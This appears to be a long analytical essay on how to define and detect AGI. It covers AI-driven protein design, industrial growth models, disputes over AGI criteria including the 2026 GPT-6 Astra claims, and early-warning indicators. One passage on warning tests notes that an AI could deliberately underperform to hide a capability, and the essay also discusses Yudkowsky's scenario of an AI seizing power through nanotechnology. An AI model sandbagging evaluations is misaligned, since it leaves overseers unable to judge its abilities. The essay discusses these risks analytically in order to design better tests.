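- the complexity of some systems, which makes them impossible to predict far ahead;
- constraints from people, such as laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change;
- the laws of physics themselves.

He expected these limits to hold AI back a lot at first and less over time, as it found ways around them, perhaps by designing faster experiments or better instruments. He guessed that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a tenfold acceleration. At that rate, titotal's 60 years would become six. Fitting them into Yudkowsky's week would take a roughly 3,000-fold acceleration.

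Amodei's view fits the diamond episode better than either extreme. When Moriarty's team couldn't see the diamond surface, it kept working by switching to silicon. A more intelligent team might have chosen silicon at the start. It could also have tried to invent a better microscope, but that would have been another experimental project with its own delays.

On this view, a machine's failure to build nanotechnology in a week reveals almost nothing about its intelligence. A tester would learn more by giving the machine and a team of experts the same laboratory and the same number of rounds of experiments. If the machine got further with ten experiments than the experts did with a hundred, it would have shown great ability even if neither finished. If it had years of access to a good laboratory and kept choosing uninformative experiments, lack of laboratory access would no longer explain much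 of its failure.

### What AI had designed by late 2026

The first step of the route, designing proteins that do particular jobs, has advanced very quickly. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* (Butcher, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, RFdiffusion3, that generates a protein together with the molecules it has to act on. It is a diffusion model, a kind of AI that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into something that resembles its training examples. Earlier versions mostly arranged the protein's backbone, but this one places every atom, so a scientist can specify exactly where the atoms that perform a reaction should go.

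In October 2026, *Science* published a paper on RFdiffusion3, an AI system that designs proteins at the atomic level. IT之家's Chinese report on the paper, *AI 系统 RFdiffusion3 能从原子层面设计蛋白质，可在实验中实现预期功能*, says that RFdiffusion3 did better than its predecessor on 37 of 41 active sites taken from known enzymes and ran about ten times as fast. In the laboratory, the researchers made some of the enzymes it designed, including one that breaks down the toxic compound paraoxon, and these enzymes performed the intended reactions.

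In the same month, David Baker's laboratory succeeded at a harder task, creating proteases (enzymes that cut other proteins) unlike any known natural ones. The bonds that proteases cut are so stable that about half would still be intact after 600 years in plain water, according to Hindustan Times' *Making biological scissors from scratch*. Some of the new enzymes sped up the cutting as much as a billion times, enough to break half the bonds in about 19 seconds. One enzyme made more than 3,500 cuts, and others cut specially prepared target proteins inside living human cells.

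An AI program designed these proteases in the sense that it generated the proteins. People chose the targets and supplied the small arrangement of atoms that does the cutting, and the program then found a protein that could hold those atoms in place. *Computational design of metalloproteases* (2025) names a specialised version of RFdiffusion2, not RFdiffusion3, as the program for the enzymes that use zinc, and *Computational design of cysteine proteases* used it for the other type.

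Some designed enzymes are now about as precise as Drexler's plan requires. Technology Networks' *Faster, More Stable Enzymes Designed Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a method from Graz University of Technology that placed an enzyme's working atoms within about 0.1 nanometres of their intended positions. Measurements of the finished proteins confirmed this. The team tested only 35 sequences and found active enzymes for different types of reaction. But holding a few atoms in the right place inside a protein is much easier than moving them to a series of places on command.

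On 21 October, Baker's institute and the chip company NVIDIA released a newer model, RFD4-Proteina, which can use more computation on harder problems. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) reports success rates five to ten times higher on computational benchmarks. One researcher used the model to design a pesticide-degrading enzyme in a few days, and the enzyme worked many times better than an earlier one that had taken months to design.

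These results support both sides of the dispute. Better computation has removed much trial and error, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But when design takes only days, laboratory work makes up a larger share of the total time. A 2026 review, *Understanding the strengths and limitations of recombinant protein studies*, concludes that for several kinds of designed protein, the limiting step has already moved from computation to experiments on the finished molecules.

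### A protein that walks

Molecular manufacturing needs proteins that move in a controlled way, which are much harder to make than proteins that fold into a fixed shape. Heiner Linke, a physicist at Lund University, says most of the new designed proteins have a single, well-defined structure, and many people see designing proteins that move as the next great challenge.

Linke and a large international team made progress on this in July 2026. Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track*, describe a protein called Tumbleweed with three legs. Each foot comes from a different bacterial protein that grips a particular DNA sequence only when a certain small molecule or metal ion is present. The DNA track repeats the three matching sites in order, and the researchers make Tumbleweed walk by changing the liquid around it:

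1. With the chemicals for feet A and B in the liquid, both feet grip the track.
2. The researchers replace the chemical for A with the one for C. Foot A lets go, and C lands on the next site.
3. They replace the chemical for B with the one for A. Foot B lets go, and A lands one site further on.
4. They keep changing the chemicals in the same order to continue the walk, or reverse the order to bring Tumbleweed back.

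Each step covers 16 nanometres, and the team changed the liquid every seven seconds. Individual walkers took up to 11 steps up and down a short track before they came off. When one foot could attach to either the correct site or a more distant one, it was on the correct site about 65% of the time.

In Xinhua's *Scientists in Australia reveal first artificial protein motor capable of directional movement* (2026), team member Paul Curmi says Tumbleweed has a range of about 100 nanometres and a speed of about 1 nanometre per second. These figures match what Nilsson and colleagues' model predicted for a much longer track than the one they tested.

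Kinesin, a natural protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. Each step is about 8 nanometres long, so it can travel 1,600 nanometres a second, more than a thousand times as fast as Tumbleweed. It also runs on fuel from the cell, while Tumbleweed needs someone to keep changing the liquid. In Technology Networks' *Lab-Built Protein Motor Mimics Motion of Cellular Machinery*, Linke compares Tumbleweed to a one-year-old who can take a few steps while holding someone's hand.

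*Motility of an autonomous protein-based artificial motor* describes another artificial walker, the Lawnmower, which is a ball covered in protein-cutting enzymes. It cuts a lawn of short protein chains as it moves, which pushes it towards the uncut parts. It is faster than Tumbleweed and needs no outside control, but it destroys its track. Rosetta Commons' *De-novo design of a random protein walker* (2025) describes walkers that move randomly along a protein fibre.

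| Walker | Speed in nanometres per second | Origin of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Kinesin | Up to about 1,600 | Evolution |
| Lawnmower | Up to 80 | People, using existing enzymes |
| Tumbleweed | About 1 | People, mostly using natural protein parts |
| Random walker | No consistent direction | People, using the design program Rosetta |

The team designed Tumbleweed without AI. They published the concept in 2009, long before AlphaFold 2, and later used AlphaFold 2 only to model the shape of the finished protein. Nilsson and colleagues say they assembled it from well-understood parts because designers still struggle to create proteins that move as a motor requires. This policy of choosing predictable components worked, but Curmi describes the result as the culmination of two decades of research.

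The scenario's next stage requires a protein machine that takes instructions and builds something. Tumbleweed takes very simple instructions, a sequence of liquids, but it builds nothing. A generally intelligent AI might combine the new enzymes with a walker much faster than people have, but it would still have to find out, as Nilsson and colleagues did, how often the feet land in the wrong place.

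### Robots and factories instead of molecules

The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario turns to nanotechnology because ordinary factories are slow, but ordinary factories already exist. Drexler himself writes that nanotechnology's prospects matter less than they might seem to, because AI-driven advances in robotics, production and research have broadly similar implications.

*The Industrial Explosion*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, examines this possibility and describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Forethought thinks could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories, and the total stock doubles about once a year. In the third, nanotechnology might eventually allow machines to copy themselves in days or weeks.

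The speed of the robot stage depends mainly on how much new equipment the existing equipment can produce. Suppose robots and factories that cost $100 billion turn out $10 billion worth of new robots and factories a year, after paying for materials and energy. If the owners put all of it to work, the stock grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. If the same equipment produced its full $100 billion cost in a year, the stock would double in one. In general, where r is yearly output as a share of the equipment's cost:

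doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + r)

| Yearly output as a share of cost | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 72 years |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 31 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 10 years |

AI could raise this share by keeping machines running through the night, finding faults before they stop a production line, or redesigning a robot to do the same work at half the cost. If new equipment adds 10% to the stock each year but 4% of the stock wears out, the stock grows by only 6% a year and takes about 12 years to double.

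The table also assumes that the factories can make everything they need. Suppose they make 95% of a robot and buy the rest, mostly computer chips, from plants whose output grows by 20% a year. Once any stockpile runs out, robot production can't grow faster than 20% a year either, unless the robots learn to work with fewer chips or the AI builds chip plants too. The same could happen with electricity, copper or building permits. An intelligent planner can look for solutions to each shortage, but many of them involve digging or building, which takes time.

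Even industry that doubled every year would grow more slowly than nanotechnology might. At one doubling a day, a millionth of a gram of molecular machinery would grow to about a billion tonnes in 70 days, while industry that doubled every year would grow by about 14%. But industry would start from a vast base, so it could change the world long before anyone got the first molecular machine to work.

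Robots and factories could also speed up the development of nanotechnology. An AI held back by slow experiments could build automated laboratories that prepare samples around the clock and run thousands of tests at once. titotal points out that this would be a massive undertaking, since the AI would have to do it without nanotechnology. An AI might therefore need large-scale infrastructure before it could develop molecular machines, whereas in Yudkowsky's story the molecular machines come first.

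If rapid infrastructure counts as a mark of intelligence no matter how the AI obtains it, robots and factories should count too. But an AI that starts with a car company has a huge advantage over an identical one that starts with an office. A tester could allow for this by putting the AI in charge of a factory and comparing the doubling time it achieves with what good human managers achieved in the same factory.

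## Why thresholds are hard to fix and to recognise in time

A tester who compares an AI with good factory managers still has to decide by how much it must outperform them to pass. People have faced a similar decision about AGI in a contract, a forecasting contest, a bet and a product launch, and had trouble with the pass mark each time.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, because a clause in its agreement with Microsoft would then end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' public statements. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, the only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which described it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable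 work. Willison remarks that such a contract needs a more concrete definition.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it might declare this too early. The worry was reasonable, because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a more concrete test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

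The profit test made commercial sense because the investors could collect their return before losing their rights. But it is a strange measure of intelligence, since profits also depend on what competitors charge. Someone would also have to estimate how much a system could earn before it had earned it.

Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights, so both companies still had a stake in the verdict. Microsoft did not say who would sit on the panel or what test they would apply. Under another term, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to thresholds of computing power, which are much clearer because engineers can measure computing power.

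In February 2026, a joint statement published by Microsoft left the definition and the procedure unchanged. In April, the companies made both largely irrelevant by replacing an event they might have fought over with dates and a sum of money. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead.

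### The Metaculus criteria

The forecasting website Metaculus also needs criteria, because its staff have to decide when a question has an answer. In 2020 it asked when someone would announce the first general AI system, and required a single system to do four things:

1. pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask it;
2. assemble a complicated model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from written instructions when it has suitable robotic hardware;
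3. average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and get at least 75% in every subject;
4. solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a standard programming test at the first attempt.

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its exam answers, for example, or report on its progress with the car.

These criteria were a tougher version of a set Metaculus had used earlier that year. The earlier set required an AI to pass an easier Turing test, solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, score well on a school mathematics exam, and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus kept the earlier question open as one about "weakly general" AI. That was better than changing its criteria, because people can still tell what the old forecasts were about.

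Precise criteria can still go wrong. The easier question refers to the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest last held in 2019, so somebody has to decide which newer test is equivalent. Some of the exam questions are also faulty. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so a system that knew virology perfectly might miss the 75% mark. The model car requirement excludes a system that does all desk work at an expert level but is clumsy with its hands, although METR's definition would count it as AGI.

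### Ten tasks, eight needed

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI systems would be able to perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In brief, the tasks are to:

1. follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters;
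2. read a new novel and answer similar questions;
3. write short biographies and obituaries without making things up;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description;
7. write books of Pulitzer Prize quality;
8. write screenplays of Oscar quality;
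9. make scientific discoveries of Nobel Prize quality;
10. turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement.

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds at eight tasks, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it doesn't. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to break even. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. On related questions, forecasters put the chance that AI would handle novels before 2030 at 99%, and proofs at 90%. They doubted the deadline and the number of tasks more than AI's ability to do tasks like these.

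The pass mark of eight is higher than it looks. To reach it, a machine must match the best writers or scientists alive in at least one of tasks 7 to 9, because there are only seven other tasks. Commenters on Marcus and Brundage's post objected that these three tasks verge on superintelligence. A loss for Brundage would therefore be poor evidence that AGI in the ordinary human-level sense has not arrived.

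In other ways the pass mark may be too low. The bet refers to "AI systems", in the plural, so eight special-purpose systems might be enough. One reader complained that the bet doesn't require repeatable success. If a model writes a brief without invented cases only 20% of the time, it still has an 89% chance of producing at least one such brief in ten attempts. When asked about ambiguous films, Marcus replied that the judges have broad discretion. They could use it to reject flukes, but it also makes it harder for either side to know beforehand what will count.

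In early 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. On 3 September 2026, he still knew of no AI that had succeeded at any, according to a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Three days later, he thought OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra might succeed at one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

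That count now looks low for AI systems as a whole. Astra has translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, and Claude helped translate the Riemann proof, so task 10 seems close or done. Both proofs may also satisfy task 9 if mathematics counts as science, but Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so it is doubtful that it meets the condition of "little or no human involvement". For task 4, the leading models learn unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games very efficiently, but those games are much smaller than most commercial video games. The judges can consider further evidence until the end of 2027.

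### September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes him as saying that people could attribute the new era to this model, the last one or the next one. Diario TI reports that he personally thought AGI was here but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

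Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that Huang also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips behind Astra and another 400,000 on the way.

Huang had made the same claim earlier in the year using a much easier test, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. That test was whether an AI agent could create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Between the two announcements, he called the term AGI effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*.

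The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). It points out that neither man had specified a definition, test or threshold. It compares Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, video games, robots, driverless cars and the Marcus-Brundage tasks. Its first finding is that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

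Astra had strong but uneven results on the tests it had taken. These are some of the scores that the AGI Society lists, apart from ARC-AGI-3:

| Test | What it involves | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work with text commands | 57.9% |
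| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating office workflows | 41.4% |

The evidence had many gaps. The AGI Society had only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence.

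A newer model may not match an older one's results. In the conversation tests, GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-5, though the games were shorter. AGI Society makes a similar point about the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a different OpenAI model. Astra may not be able to do everything that several systems can do between them.

### What makes a pass mark slip

People can disagree about the same results partly because an AI's abilities are uneven. Suppose a test consists of FrontierMath and AutomationBench, with a pass mark of 75%. Astra averages 69.5% and fails if the two count equally, but it passes if mathematics counts for 60% or more of the total. People could defend either weighting, so a tester has to choose the weights before seeing the scores.

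The human standard can move just as easily. "As good as a person" might mean as good as an ordinary adult, a well-educated one, a specialist in the task, or the best person in the world. For example, OpenAI estimates that the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is well above the average tester's performance. Expectations of people also change over time. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova says that knowing a lot of facts was a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet.

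Testers often set a pass mark without specifying what resources the system may use. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, so an 80% threshold would be useless without a rule about memory. The number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help can also change whether a system passes.

The people who judge whether AI has reached a threshold can have a stake in the answer. Business Today reports that Marcus complained that Huang had given no evidence or definitions, and called his announcement an attempted takeover of a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that some people have weakened the definition of AGI as commercial incentives have grown. Huang benefits if customers think that more chips will produce more intelligence. But Marcus has money and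 a long public record of scepticism at stake, which could tempt him to make the threshold stricter. The AI effect also makes it stricter.

A judge with a stake in the result can still be right. Fixing the tasks, their weights, the human comparison and the resources in advance reduces the risk of bias by leaving the judge less to decide.

### Scoring the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a way to check whether a definition is precise enough for that. Its framework, DAF-AGI, borrows from design science, the study of how to build useful tools and procedures. It rates a definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

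- **Operationalizability:** could competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
- **Generality:** does it require breadth across different fields, or transfer to unfamiliar conditions?
- **Autonomy:** is it clear whether the system must set its own goals or may wait for a person's instructions?
- **Reference standard:** is it clear whom or what the system has to match?
- **Stability:** will the same rule mean the same thing later, and do changes apply only to future results?

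A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rule. The framework has no total score because a total could hide a serious weakness.

The popular idea that AGI means beating humans at cognitive tasks rates low on generality, autonomy and reference standard because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the humans. OpenAI's charter definition gets "partial" on all five criteria. The $100 billion profit test is not one of the scored definitions, but it would probably do fairly well on reference standard, since a sum of money is clear, and very badly on generality.

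The framework's author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, also used it to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based definition supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of ability, psychological profiles and efficient learning did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

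These verdicts depend on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best contest entry scored 24% on an earlier ARC test. The efficient-learning verdict would be harder to defend now. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and rated them alone, and he says others still need to try the ratings independently. Two raters might well disagree about where "partial" ends. Even so, the criteria would have been useful in September, because even just asking Brockman and Huang about the reference standard would have forced them to explain what they meant.

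### Does generality depend on the tasks chosen?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more radical argument, that it is meaningless to call a system AGI without specifying the tasks. His definition has four parts: a family of tasks, a distribution that determines how likely each task is to come up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. He then lists nine requirements, including adaptation, robustness and the ability to use tools. The one that matters most here is breadth:

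P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the pass mark for a single task and δ is the share of tasks the system may fail. If δ is 10%, the system has to pass at least 90% of the tasks, weighted by how often they come up.

His first theorem is that a system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he takes one task that a system does well and another that it does worse, and treats each as a complete distribution. But a single-task distribution is not broad in any ordinary sense. If every task were addition, a pocket calculator would meet the breadth requirement. The proof therefore shows more about a gap in the definition, which sets no minimum variety of tasks, than about general intelligence. People can disagree about the right mixture of tasks and still agree that addition alone is too narrow.

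Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. He takes a task that the system fails and mixes in enough of it to push the system's failures above the permitted share. This works, but his theorem requires the added share to be larger than δ, so the change is not arbitrarily small.

How much change a system can tolerate depends on the margin by which it passed. If it currently fails a share f of tasks, its failures must rise by more than δ − f before it loses the breadth property. If δ is 10%, a system that fails 4% of tasks keeps the property after any change that shifts less than six percentage points of the probability from some tasks to others. A system that fails 9.9% could lose it after a shift of just over a tenth of a point. So Majumdar is right about systems that barely pass, and testers should report the margin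 as well as whether the system passed.

He also claims that no computable procedure can certify AGI without error. The claim relies on the kind of argument computer scientists use to show that no program can answer certain questions about every possible program. A tester doesn't need to judge every possible program, and can instead run one machine on a fixed set of tasks, with a time limit, and see what happens.

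Sampling can provide useful evidence even when the set of tasks is too large to run in full. A machine that failed 10% of tasks would pass 29 randomly drawn tasks in a row less than 5% of the time, because 0.9^29 is about 0.047. Such a result gives no certainty, and it applies only to the tasks the tester sampled from. Majumdar's argument is sound to this extent. Someone who says that a machine is AGI should say over which tasks and with what resources, and Brockman and Huang did not.

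### A test that comes too late

Even a clear threshold can be useless as a warning. An AI that has built rapid infrastructure is already very powerful, so testers can't use that threshold to find out in advance whether the AI is dangerous.

Lowering the threshold gains little time. If the mass of molecular machinery doubles every day, a tester who sets the threshold at a kilogram instead of a tonne will get the result only about ten days earlier, or about ten hours earlier if it doubles every hour.

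It would be better to recognise the ability before the AI uses it, as Arbital's idea of a pivotal capability requires, but the ability to build something is much harder to observe than the thing itself. A tester could ask for a design and have experts assess it, but the delays and disputes over the diamond tools suggest that experts can't reliably judge molecular factories on paper. An AI with a reason to hide its skill could also do badly on purpose.

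A test for warning purposes has to accept more false alarms than a test for awarding a prize. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss, it is worth taking once the chance of the loss exceeds 2%. Someone who waits for proof will act far too late. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* likewise says that a definition meant to trigger protective action early can reasonably tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in one meant to settle public claims.

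### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect a clear signal. He starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

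Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm lets people leave a building without feeling foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Smoke coming under a door may be better evidence of a fire, but it doesn't have this effect. He thinks no event before AGI will have it either, and that people who wait for such an event will wait until it is too late.

He supports this with cases in which even the inventors of a technology misjudged how close it was. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was very unlikely, but he oversaw the first one three years later. Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a long silence,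 one of them named a high score on the pronoun puzzles that Metaculus later used.

The experiment is good evidence that people hesitate to act alone. The historical cases are weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky picked striking ones and doesn't count the technologies that were fifty years away. The pronoun forecast also seems to have narrowly held, since programs reached about 90% in 2019. The cases do show that an expert's feeling that something is far off can be wrong by decades.

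A more recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came about nine years earlier than forecasters expected. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky comparing the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium is not immediately deadly, but the same process might soon produce weapons-grade uranium.

People had named this proof in advance as a warning sign. That does not refute Yudkowsky's argument about alarms, because they had not generally agreed on what to do if it appeared.

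### Tracking earlier indicators

One reply to Yudkowsky is that people don't need a single alarm if they can measure progress towards the threshold. For example, OpenAI estimated in October that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, twice the share in March. Research ability is worth tracking because an AI that does AI research can speed up development of the next one. It can also be measured long before a molecular factory exists.

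Forecasts of when the percentage will reach 90% are uncertain, because each is based on two measurements and the remaining tasks may be the hardest. If the percentage kept rising by 23 points every seven months, it would reach 90% around the end of 2027. For tasks of four to eight hours, the same method gives the spring of 2028.

OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to hand over. The figure will rise without any improvement in the models if staff learn to avoid tasks that AI does badly, and it will understate improvement if they respond to better models by handing over harder work. Having an outside group run a fixed set of private tasks on every new model would remove much of this uncertainty and some of OpenAI's influence over its own score.

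OpenAI has suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. A base model is a language model before its developers train it further to follow instructions and do tasks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower perplexity. If a model gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

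Perplexity has advantages as an indicator because it changes gradually, requires no human baseline, and is available before a company builds a product around the model. But later training can greatly improve a model's ability to do research or use a computer without changing the base model's perplexity. Nobody knows what perplexity would correspond to the ability to design a protein machine, either. Perplexity would therefore work better alongside the research figure than instead of it.

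Indicators like these partly answer Yudkowsky's argument because they can make progress visible early, but they give people no reason to act together unless someone has committed to a specific action at a specific score. For example, a company could promise that if a model completes 70% of a fixed set of day-long research tasks, outside testers will examine it before the company's own staff use it. That threshold would be as arbitrary as the ones in the coffee test, and reaching it would not prove that the model was AGI. But outsiders could check whether the company had kept its promise, and testers would examine the model before it had built anything.
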